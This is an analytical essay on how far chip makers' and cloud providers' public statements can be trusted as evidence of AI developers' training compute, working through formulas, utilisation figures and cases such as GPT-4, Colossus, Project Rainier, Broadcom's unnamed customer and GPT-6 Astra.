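# How Reliable Are Chip Suppliers' Public Statements About Their Customers' AI Training Compute?

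## What training compute is and who is in a position to know it

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced that OpenAI had trained its model GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. What does a reader learn from this about how much computation went into the model?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's machines carry out to train a model. A developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI. A supplier is a chip maker, cloud company or data-centre builder that sells or rents hardware to the developer. The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

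Outsiders want to know a model's training compute for several reasons. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, argued in *Please Report Your Compute* that routine reporting would help people separate progress due to scale from progress due to better algorithms, and forecast new capabilities. Some laws impose duties when a model's training compute exceeds a set number of FLOP; Epoch AI estimates that the first model past 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Governments that restrict chip exports want to know how much hardware was used to train a model from a restricted country, and analysts use the same numbers to compare national capabilities. Investors are interested because large training runs mean large orders for chips.

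### Two formulas

The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds × utilisation

Here C is training compute, peak FLOP/s is the top speed on the chip's datasheet, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run uses for useful work. Utilisation is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and no developer can divide the work perfectly among thousands of them.

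The architecture-based estimate ignores the machines and starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives the 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. The shortcut leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. How much this matters depends on the model's design and the length of the text.

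In a hypothetical case, a developer runs 1,000 GPUs (the processors used to train most AI models) for one week, or 604,800 seconds. Each GPU has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and utilisation is 40%. The first formula gives 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 604,800 × 0.4, or about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. In that week, the developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), which is also 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

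Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which the developer splits much of the network into blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, only the active parameters, those that a given token uses, belong in the formula. If the invented model had 100 billion parameters in total and 20 billion active, its training compute would still be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and using the total would overstate it by a factor of five.

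The developer Reflection published unusually full figures for its Beam model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so both formulas can be applied to it. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, used 23.8 trillion tokens. The second formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reflection used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Utilisation averaged 18% while training was progressing, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the finished model. The rest went on crashes, restarts, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. With these figures, the first formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

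The two answers differ by less than a tenth, but Reflection calculated its utilisation with the same six-operations rule, so the agreement mostly shows that the calculations are consistent. If Reflection had published only its chip count and dates, an outsider could have estimated the compute by assuming a typical utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to its own methods, gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs. Applying that range to the full 21.9 days would give between 7.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2.3 to 3.9 times too high, even with the exact number of chips.

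### What a chip count leaves out

Duration is the most obvious omission. A thousand chips running for a month do the same work as thirty thousand running for a day, so careful reports give GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours each one ran.

Utilisation varies more than the usual 30–50% suggests. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), co-written by Nvidia researchers trying to raise utilisation, reports 44–52% of peak. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 21% for pretraining, 14% for a later stage on long texts and 8% for another intermediate stage. Utilisation for Reflection's Beam fell from 21% during the steadiest part of pretraining to 7.7% during training on very long texts. One model can therefore have several utilisation figures, and the highest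 should not be applied to the whole run.

A training compute figure also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Recent Nvidia training chips have roughly twice the peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit or a 16-bit operation as one FLOP, so a developer that moves to 8 bits can report more training compute from the same chips in the same time. If a developer does not name the format, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one.

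Datasheet figures can also mislead. Nvidia specifies 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of 16-bit throughput for its GB200 NVL72 rack, a cabinet that links 72 GPUs so that they work as one unit. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that this figure is for "sparse" arithmetic, a mode that skips some of the numbers. The ordinary rate is half that, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU, so using the headline figure doubles a compute estimate. The same paper measures 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak. This choice is legitimate and the paper explains it, but it means that a utilisation percentage is hard to use without the peak it refers to.

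The type of chip matters at least as much. Nvidia's V100, which developers were using in 2020, peaks at 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists 312 × 10¹² for its successor, the A100, and 989 × 10¹² for the next generation, the H100. On paper, a GPU in a GB200 rack is about twenty times as fast as a V100.

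Even if the supplier names the chip, training compute also depends on how long the run lasts and on utilisation. For example, 100,000 GPUs, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days at 20% utilisation, but ten times as much, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in 120 days at 50%. Neither scenario is implausible. If the developer trained in 8 bits and managed to keep the same utilisation, the higher figure would double.

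The last omission is harder to fix with arithmetic because it concerns what counts as training. After pretraining, developers now put models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for this stage of Beam over about four weeks, compared with 6,144 for pretraining. But for every GPU that was updating the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others were running it to produce attempts, so perhaps 1,600 to 2,100 GPUs were doing training in the narrow sense. A supplier could truthfully say that Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 chips or on more than 10,000, and a reader could not tell from either number which stage it described.

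Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) shows that the definition of training compute can change which model appears to have used more. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 by that measure. Including the experiments that came before the final run probably reverses the order. Epoch AI also asks whether a large model's own training should count toward a smaller model's total if the large model writes training text for the smaller one, a question that has no settled answer.

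### Five meanings of "has N chips"

Even the N is slippery. Public statements use it for at least five different quantities, and each is usually smaller than the one before.

- **Sold.** The chip maker has shipped N chips, or merely booked the order. Some may be in transit or in storage.
- **Installed.** N chips sit in racks in a data centre.
- **Powered.** The site has enough electricity and cooling to run N chips at once.
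- **Reserved.** The developer has set N chips aside for one training run.
- **Used.** N chips did the work of that run.

The gap between installed and used exists even in a well-run cluster. Reflection assigned 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to its main job and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less urgent work in the meantime. If the whole pretraining run followed that pattern, its 6,144 GPUs sat in 96 racks that held 6,912. A supplier counting racks and a developer counting GPUs at work would differ by an eighth, with nobody misleading anybody. (A statement that confuses racks with GPUs altogether is out by a factor of 72.)

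The gap between what a company owns and what it can spare for one training run is far wider. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and tied up about half the fleet for three months. He thought this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for inference (answering its users). The same article includes an estimate that inference took up 44% of OpenAI's compute.

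A data center's size is even weaker evidence of how much compute went into any one model. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. It could equally host one much larger run, hundreds of small experiments, or no training at all.

### Who can observe what

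Each company in the chain sees a different part of this. The table shows what each can normally observe without asking the developer, though contracts vary and some suppliers will see more.

| Company | What it can observe itself | What it needs the developer to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chips shipped, their type and the direct buyer; technical problems that its engineers help to solve | Which chips worked on which model, for how long, and at what utilisation |
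| Cloud company | Machines rented to the developer, hours switched on, power drawn, hardware faults | How the developer divided those machines among jobs; parameters and tokens; work done at other sites |
| Data-centre builder | Power and cooling capacity, and the date each hall was ready | Almost everything about the model |
| Developer | Chips, dates, utilisation, number format, parameters, tokens and stages | Nothing that either formula requires |

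The chip maker's row is the one that outsiders most easily overrate. Nvidia works closely with its largest customers. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, describes how OpenAI tuned a model to answer faster on Nvidia's chips, and an OpenAI engineer there credits Nvidia's tools and documentation. But the post covers inference and doesn't report how long OpenAI trained the model or at what utilisation. Supplying the software doesn't give a chip maker a view of the run either. Reflection built its training system from Megatron-LM, the code behind the 2021 paper co-written by Nvidia researchers, and then ran it privately. Nvidia provided both the chips and the starting code, but would still have had to ask how many tokens Beam was trained on.

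A cloud company is better placed than a chip supplier to know how much compute a customer uses for training. Reflection's report says that its provider traced and repaired power faults, so the provider was watching individual machines. But Reflection assigned jobs with its own scheduling software, moved less urgent jobs onto spare GPUs, and at one point used the cluster for other purposes for a total of 1.7 days. To the provider, much of this would look like one customer keeping its machines busy. Reflection also spread the simulated environments for its reinforcement learning over two clouds and four regions, so no single provider hosted the whole project.

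A developer can tell its supplier the rest, and may well do so for a flagship model. The supplier's announcement is then second-hand. It can be accurate, but it adds no independent measurement, and readers usually cannot tell which parts the supplier observed and which parts the developer told it.

This matters because developers mostly do not publish the figures themselves. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases of open models, which anyone can download and whose developers might be expected to disclose more than others. Only two of the 41 met the study's standard for disclosing the compute of the final training run. Some others gave GPU-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail about the method or stage of training to meet the standard.

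## Suppliers' announcements when the developer has given no figure

When a developer publishes no figure, its supplier's announcement often contains the only number anyone can quote. Suppliers make at least four different claims in these announcements, and outsiders can check some much more easily than others, but readers tend to take them all as disclosures about training.

The most direct claim is that a developer trained a particular model on the supplier's product. For example, Buck, in *Thousands of NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs Now Live at CoreWeave*, announced on Nvidia's blog that IBM was training the next of its Granite models on GPUs at CoreWeave, a cloud company. An IBM vice-president praised the hardware in the same post, so IBM has publicly put its name to the claim. The number is another matter. Buck wrote only of "thousands" of GPUs, which could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and an outsider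 has no way to narrow it down. (He also mentioned 110,000 GPUs, but that is the largest size CoreWeave offers, and he didn't attribute it to any customer.)

A supplier may instead announce that a cluster of N chips exists. This is easier to check, since a large cluster needs buildings, cooling equipment and a power connection, all of which leave evidence. That evidence puts limits on the chip count, but it doesn't show which model, if any, the developer trained there.

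When an announcement says that a customer *will* deploy N chips, someone has to remember to check it after the deadline. The plan can be far larger than the hardware delivered so far. In *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), which is typical of such announcements although it comes from a developer, OpenAI described sites under development that would run over 2 million chips. It was published in July, a month after Oracle, OpenAI's supplier, had begun delivering the first racks of Nvidia's GB200.

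Finally, a supplier may report an order without naming the customer. The order's value is fairly easy to check, because a listed company eventually has to report it as revenue in audited accounts. But outsiders can only guess who the buyer is until someone reveals it.

### Nvidia's 1.8-trillion-parameter example

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the best-known figures of this sort on stage in March 2024, and many people took them as a disclosure of how OpenAI had trained GPT-4. According to Chiang's unofficial transcript in *Think in Context*, Huang gave two sets of numbers, some way apart in the talk.

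In the first passage, he said that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters and needed several trillion tokens. He multiplied these to get "30 40 50 billion quadrillion" operations, or 3 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He said operations "per second", but this must have been a slip, because he then calculated that a GPU doing a quadrillion operations per second would need 30 billion seconds, about 1,000 years, which is only correct if the figure is a total.

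Later he said that training a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters "apparently" took three to five months on 25,000 GPUs. The transcript has "25,000 amp", which must mean Nvidia's Ampere generation, to which the A100 belongs. He said the same job would take 90 days with about 8,000 GPUs and 15 megawatts on the next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. On Blackwell, the generation he was launching, he said it would take the same time with 2,000 GPUs and 4 megawatts.

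The Hopper figures can go straight into the hardware formula, with the H100's 16-bit peak and a utilisation of 35%:

8,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 7,776,000 seconds × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, an independent research institute, estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the face of it, this agrees with the figure from Nvidia's chief executive to within about 5%.

This result should not impress a reader much. The 35% utilisation is an assumption, and the answer would be 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% and 3.1 × 10²⁵ at 50%. More importantly, the 8,000 GPUs are hypothetical. Huang was describing what the job would need on Hopper, and he had just attributed the real run to Ampere. The ratio of 25,000 to 8,000 is 3.1, and on paper an H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100, so the simplest explanation is that somebody at Nvidia divided the Ampere figure by the difference in speed. Running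 25,000 A100s for 90 days at 35% utilisation also gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Hopper figure therefore adds no information to the Ampere figure, and the remaining question is where the 25,000 came from.

Huang's figures were already in circulation. In July 2023, eight months before the keynote, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it presented as inside details of GPT-4, including about 1.8 trillion parameters and about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at a utilisation in the low-to-mid thirties of percent. Those inputs give almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which probably draws on them. If Huang was repeating the same report, his figures and Epoch AI's estimate probably agree because they share a source. If he had heard the figures from OpenAI, or from Microsoft, whose data centres OpenAI used, his statement would be some confirmation of the report.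 His word "apparently" suggests he was repeating it, since people don't usually say that about things they know first-hand, but this is weak evidence. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 can't be used to check the figures because it omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute.

The parameter calculation in the first passage, which Huang introduced as "CEO math", doesn't provide a second check either. He used all 1.8 trillion parameters. On a page about its GB200 NVL72 rack, Nvidia calls its 1.8-trillion-parameter example "GPT-MoE-1.8T", where MoE stands for mixture-of-experts, so he should have counted only the active parameters. His result of 3 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is also hard to reconcile with the Hopper figures, which would require a utilisation of 49% to 81% in 16-bit arithmetic. It fits the Ampere figures if the run lasted the full five months. The keynote numbers are consistent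 with anything from about 2 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a useful order of magnitude but not enough to establish whether Epoch AI's estimate is right.

Nvidia has been more careful in writing than Huang was on stage. Its page on the GB200 rack uses GPT-MoE-1.8T as a benchmark workload, labels the performance results as projections, and doesn't mention OpenAI. But an AI-generated summary at the top of the page refers to 32,000 GB200 NVL72 "systems", which would contain 2.3 million GPUs at 72 each. Nvidia's engineers almost certainly meant 32,000 GPUs, because they compare "32k GB200 NVL72" with "the same number" of H100 GPUs.

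The hypothetical also sounded a little more like fact as journalists repeated it. ETCentric's *GTC* quotes The Verge as writing that training such a model "would have previously taken" 8,000 Hopper GPUs. The wording is accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for a description of something OpenAI did.

### Colossus

On 28 October 2024, Nvidia (2024) announced that xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had 100,000 Hopper GPUs. It added that xAI was using the cluster to train its Grok models and was doubling it to 200,000 GPUs. The press release therefore made separate claims about the cluster's existing hardware, its use in training, and its planned expansion.

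The release advertised networking equipment. Its most precise performance figure is that Colossus maintained "95% data throughput", against 60% for standard Ethernet. This figure measures how well data moves between the GPUs, not the utilisation used in the hardware formula. A reader who put 95% into the formula where 35% belongs would overstate training compute by a factor of 2.7.

In Nvidia's release, an xAI spokesperson and Elon Musk, xAI's owner, both praise the cluster as the world's most powerful, but neither says how many chips it has. The legal note at the end lists "features of xAI's Colossus supercomputer cluster" among the forward-looking statements that Nvidia warns may turn out differently. This shouldn't be given much weight, because lawyers write such notes to cover as much as possible and Nvidia put the 100,000 in the present tense. Still, anyone who cites the release as a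 firm commitment by Nvidia should take the note into account.

Supermicro's *xAI Colossus* also gives the figure of 100,000 GPUs, but seems to have copied it from Nvidia. Supermicro makes servers, so it had its own reasons to know the number, but the sentence containing it credits Nvidia's networking platform with connecting the GPUs, in wording very close to Nvidia's own. Lockwood, who keeps detailed technical notes on the cluster, likewise takes the construction timeline from Nvidia, and finds it unclear what part Supermicro and Dell played in the build. Much of the apparent agreement among web pages about Colossus goes back to a single press release.

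Better support came from xAI, which described Colossus as its 200,000-GPU cluster when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Nvidia had said the cluster would reach that size. xAI was still describing its own property, but it wasn't the company selling the chips. Analysts can also check the count against satellite images and power records.

None of this gives a training compute figure for any version of Grok. Nvidia reported that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, at a site that took 122 days to build, so xAI may well have started on part of the cluster. Nvidia didn't name the version of Grok or say how long xAI would train it. If xAI had used all 100,000 GPUs at 35% utilisation, it would have performed about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days and 3 × 10²⁶ in 100 days. Epoch AI's judgement that Grok-3 was the first model past 10²⁶ FLOP is consistent with a run of five weeks or more at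 that rate. But if Epoch AI based that judgement on the size of Colossus, it can't be used to confirm that size.

### Project Rainier

Amazon's announcement of 29 October 2025 is confusing, even though Amazon should know its chip counts better than Nvidia knew xAI's. Amazon designs the Trainium2 chip, runs the data centres, rents them to Anthropic and is one of Anthropic's large investors.

Amazon announced that Project Rainier, a cluster spread across several American data centres, was fully operational with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic was using it. Amazon wrote in the body of the announcement that it expected Claude, Anthropic's model, to be on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year, for "workloads including training and inference". But in the summary at the top of the same page, it wrote that Claude was "now on more than 1 million", which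 overstated the count on the day of publication by a factor of about two.

Amazon's description of the hardware contains another mistake. Amazon groups the chips into units of 64, which it calls UltraServers, and wrote that "tens of thousands" of these make up Rainier. The stated total of half a million chips would fill about 7,800. Even 20,000 UltraServers would hold 1.28 million chips, more than twice the stated total. The phrase was probably a copywriter's exaggeration, but a careful outsider might have taken it as confirmation of the one-million-chip figure.

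Press reports then shifted the figure of one million chips from Claude to Rainier. Reuters' *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025) reported that Anthropic would use more than a million chips "of the infrastructure". Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) reported that Rainier itself would have over a million by the end of the year. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a campus of seven buildings holding nearly 500,000 chips and expected more than a million by the same date. At about 70,000 chips per building, that would have required filling seven more buildings in two months.

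Osipov, writing for the investment site Oninvest, had what looks like the right reading: the million would be spread over Rainier and Amazon's other data centres. A later page supports him. Writing about a further $5 billion investment in Anthropic, Amazon still gave Rainier "nearly half a million" chips. This isn't conclusive, since the number may just be the launch figure copied forward. (The boast grew in the meantime. In October 2025 Rainier was "one of the world's largest" AI clusters, and in the later account it had been larger than any other in the world when it launched.)

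The half-million chip figure has been stable, unlike the million. Amazon said that Rainier provides more than five times the compute power Anthropic used to train its previous models. This compares the capacity of two sets of machines without giving a number for either. The million chips explicitly include inference. Amazon's announcement gives the speed of a Trainium2 only as "trillions of calculations a second", which is true of every AI chip mentioned so far, including the V100s of 2020. Readers can't use the announcement to estimate a FLOP count for Claude, even roughly.

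### Broadcom's mystery customer

Broadcom helps other companies design AI chips, which it calls XPUs, and then supplies the chips. On its September 2025 earnings call, according to VectorShift's transcript, its chief executive Hock Tan said that Broadcom had been working with several prospective customers "on their own AI accelerators". He said that one of them, which he didn't name, had now placed production orders and become its fourth XPU customer, with over $10 billion of orders for AI racks.

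Broadcom did not name its new $10 billion customer, but Newsio's *Broadcom stock jumps 15% on new $10 billion customer* (2025) reported analysts' view that it was OpenAI. A day later, IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips* (2025) stated the guess as fact in its headline. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor* called it a rumour but still based an estimate on it, suggesting that the order could amount to several million processors. At three million, that would be about $3,300 per processor, including racks and networking, whereas leading AI chips cost many times as much.

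Broadcom has denied that OpenAI was the $10 billion customer. Newsio's *Broadcom’s chip president says mystery $10 billion customer isn’t OpenAI* (2025) reported that Charlie Kawwas, the president of Broadcom's chip business, said so on television beside OpenAI's president on 13 October 2025. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* also reported the denial. The guess was still reasonable, because OpenAI (2025) did announce a deal with Broadcom that same day, for 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI would design itself. In hindsight, though, the dates did not fit very well. Tan had told analysts in September that the fourth customer's shipments would be strong from the beginning of 2026, whereas OpenAI and Broadcom planned to start deploying OpenAI's accelerators in the second half of that year.

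On the next earnings call, in December (also transcribed by VectorShift), Tan said that Anthropic had placed the $10 billion order and that it was for racks of Ironwood, Google's latest TPU chip. Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* also reported that Anthropic was the buyer.

Tan's wording in September contributed a lot to the analysts' mistake. He had described a prospect developing its *own* accelerator, which OpenAI was doing with Broadcom. Anthropic was buying a chip that Broadcom makes for Google. Nobody could have worked out from Tan's description that the customer was Anthropic buying Google's design, and anyone who took him literally would have ruled it out.

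For three months, anyone tallying developers' hardware could have credited OpenAI with $10 billion of chips meant for Anthropic. Even with the right customer, the tally would have been poor evidence about training, because Broadcom had not yet shipped the racks and Tan had not said what the customer would use them for.

On Broadcom's December call, Tan announced a fifth XPU customer with a $1 billion order, again without naming the customer. Asked whether it was OpenAI, Broadcom confirmed only that the customer was real and the relationship would last several years, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary.

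### Statements from 2026, and which kinds have held up

The 2026 announcements are much like the older ones, but with bigger numbers. Huang's September post about GPT-6 Astra, which Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Rises Overnight After Strong Week* reproduces, ends with "400K GPUs coming online next". He was congratulating OpenAI, so presumably he meant OpenAI's GPUs, but he gave no site or date, whereas the Colossus release named a building that people could go and see. In March, Huang had said that he saw at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027, as IT-Online's *AI extends its vertical reach* (2026) reported. Investors will be able to compare that figure with Nvidia's accounts, but it doesn't help estimate how much compute any one developer has.

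Campbell and Pau report in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* that Broadcom is providing a key financial backstop for a $35 billion order of chips for Anthropic's use, and that the public announcement didn't spell out Broadcom's role. An order is normally decent evidence that a customer wants the chips and can pay for them, but it is weaker evidence when the seller has taken on part of the risk.

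Of the four kinds of claim, plain statements that a cluster exists have the best record. The size that xAI later gave for Colossus matches Nvidia's forecast, and Amazon has stuck to its figure of half a million chips for Rainier. Claims about future deployment have a mixed record. Colossus did double in size, but much of the press misreported what Amazon's million chips referred to. The announcement of an order from an unnamed customer misled people most, although the sum proved accurate. Readers most want statements about how a developer trained a named model, but the accuracy of these is the hardest to judge. The GPT-4 figures may well be right, but nobody outside OpenAI and its partners can tell, and the one apparent confirmation probably comes from the same leak.

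Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate. They come from only three suppliers, and AMD, Google and Crusoe are not among them. The sample is also skewed toward famous cases. An announcement becomes famous when the number is enormous or people argue about it, so a supplier that quietly got a customer's chip count right or wrong would not have made the news.

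## Supplier and developer accounts of the same model

OpenAI and Nvidia have both published something about the hardware behind a handful of OpenAI's models. Their accounts rarely contradict each other outright. More often, Nvidia's version is slightly broader or more exclusive than OpenAI's, or lacks a unit. These small differences can greatly change an estimate of training compute.

### GPT-6 Astra

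OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said at the pre-launch briefing that this was the first time the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs for *pretraining*. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reported this detail in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), but Axios did not.

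OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made much the same claim in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, calling Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". When the interviewer asked about the model's size and architecture, he said OpenAI wasn't discussing such details.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains no GPU count, chip name or training time, although OpenAI was evidently happy for its executives to give journalists the GPU count. The post's 17 footnotes cover things like benchmark settings and two results about prime numbers.

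Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang posted his congratulations on X. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reproduces the post, which begins "GPT-6 Astra, trained on ~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72" and ends "400K GPUs coming online next". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas.

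Huang's first sentence does not specify whether 100,000 refers to GPUs or racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks, while 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs. The Next Web described both readings, considered the smaller one almost certainly right, and noted that Nvidia had not clarified the figure as of 7 September. Nvidia appears not to have clarified it since.

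The case for the smaller reading is very strong. OpenAI had said "GPUs" three days earlier. The Abilene site could not hold 7.2 million of them. Cheddar's *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas* reported plans for eight buildings with about 60,000 chips each, or 480,000 in all, so OpenAI would have needed fifteen such campuses. Huang's post also makes little sense on the larger reading, because the 400,000 GPUs he was looking forward to would be an eighteenth of what OpenAI had just used.

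Nvidia's usual wording supports the same conclusion. Its engineers have used the same shorthand, writing "32k GB200 NVL72" when they almost certainly meant 32,000 GPUs. Nvidia also counted the planned hardware in GPUs in a post about a Microsoft cluster for OpenAI.

A third possibility, harder to dismiss by common sense, is that the figure of 100,000 counts modules rather than GPUs. "Grace Blackwell" is Nvidia's name for a module that joins one general-purpose processor, called Grace, to two Blackwell GPUs, so 100,000 modules would contain 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI's "more than 100,000" doesn't strictly rule this out, but a company that had used 200,000 GPUs in one run would presumably have said so.

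Several outlets nevertheless printed the larger reading. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported more than 100,000 NVLink72 systems in the text of *黃仁勳宣告「AGI已到來」！GPT-6 Astra狂吃10萬套輝達系統* and 100,000 systems in the headline. A Vietnamese article, Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*, went further and argued that the number was not simply 100,000 individual GPUs, shortly after reporting OpenAI's statement that it was more than 100,000 GPUs. Soha seems to have taken Huang's figure as new and more impressive information, when it was probably the same figure with a word missing.

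PC Gamer wrote "GPUs" in its headline but "server racks" in its first paragraph. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that AGI has arrived* repeated Huang's phrase without adding a unit. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* gives the figure as 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, which is the sensible reading.

Journalists also filled other gaps. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reported that training lasted 90 to 120 days and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, but gave no source for the duration. The cost follows from multiplying the duration by the number of GPUs and an hourly price, so if the duration is a guess, the cost is too. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GPUs cost $540 million for 90 days, and at $3.50 they cost about $1 billion for 120 days.

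Infobae also reported that Huang expected a next stage of *training* with 400,000 GPUs running at once. Huang had written only that the GPUs were coming online. OpenAI might use them to answer users or run experiments, or might divide them among several models.

Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", which PC Gamer printed as "So much of [Astra's] compute". The bracketed word is a reasonable guess, since Brockman had just been talking about Astra's GPUs, but he may have meant OpenAI's computing in general. He didn't say what share of the compute this work used, and a reader can't tell whether it was part of the run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

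### What the Astra statements leave open

The table shows what the hardware formula gives if OpenAI used exactly 100,000 GPUs, under two sets of assumptions about the other inputs. Both columns are illustrations, not estimates of what OpenAI did.

| Input | Low case | High case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Days | 30 | 150 | 5 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Peak FLOP/s per GPU | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ (16-bit) | 5 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 2 |
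| Training compute in FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 16 |

The high case is 16 times the low case, although both are consistent with everything OpenAI and Nvidia have said. Duration accounts for the largest part of the gap. If OpenAI had published GPU-hours instead of a GPU count, the high case would be 3.2 times the low case.

The actual compute could be below the low case or above the high case. Reflection's utilisation for Beam was only about 14% when lost time is counted, and at that level the 30-day run in the low case would total 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run could also have lasted more than 150 days, and "more than 100,000" could mean 101,000 or 130,000. Clark's remark covered only pretraining, so any reinforcement learning would add to the total.

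Still, the GPU count makes it very probable that Astra's training compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. At 25% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 of these GPUs pass that total in about 18.5 days. Reflection needed 22 days to pretrain Beam, a far smaller model than anyone would expect from a run on 100,000 GPUs. The low case is about 8 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and the high case is about 120 times, and the public statements don't help much in choosing between them.

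"Largest-ever" doesn't narrow this down, because OpenAI didn't specify the measure. If it meant the number of GPUs, the phrase adds nothing to Brockman's remark that this was the first run on more than 100,000. If it meant FLOP, we also learn that Astra's run used more than GPT-4.5's. A run could use the most GPUs but not the most FLOP if it was short.

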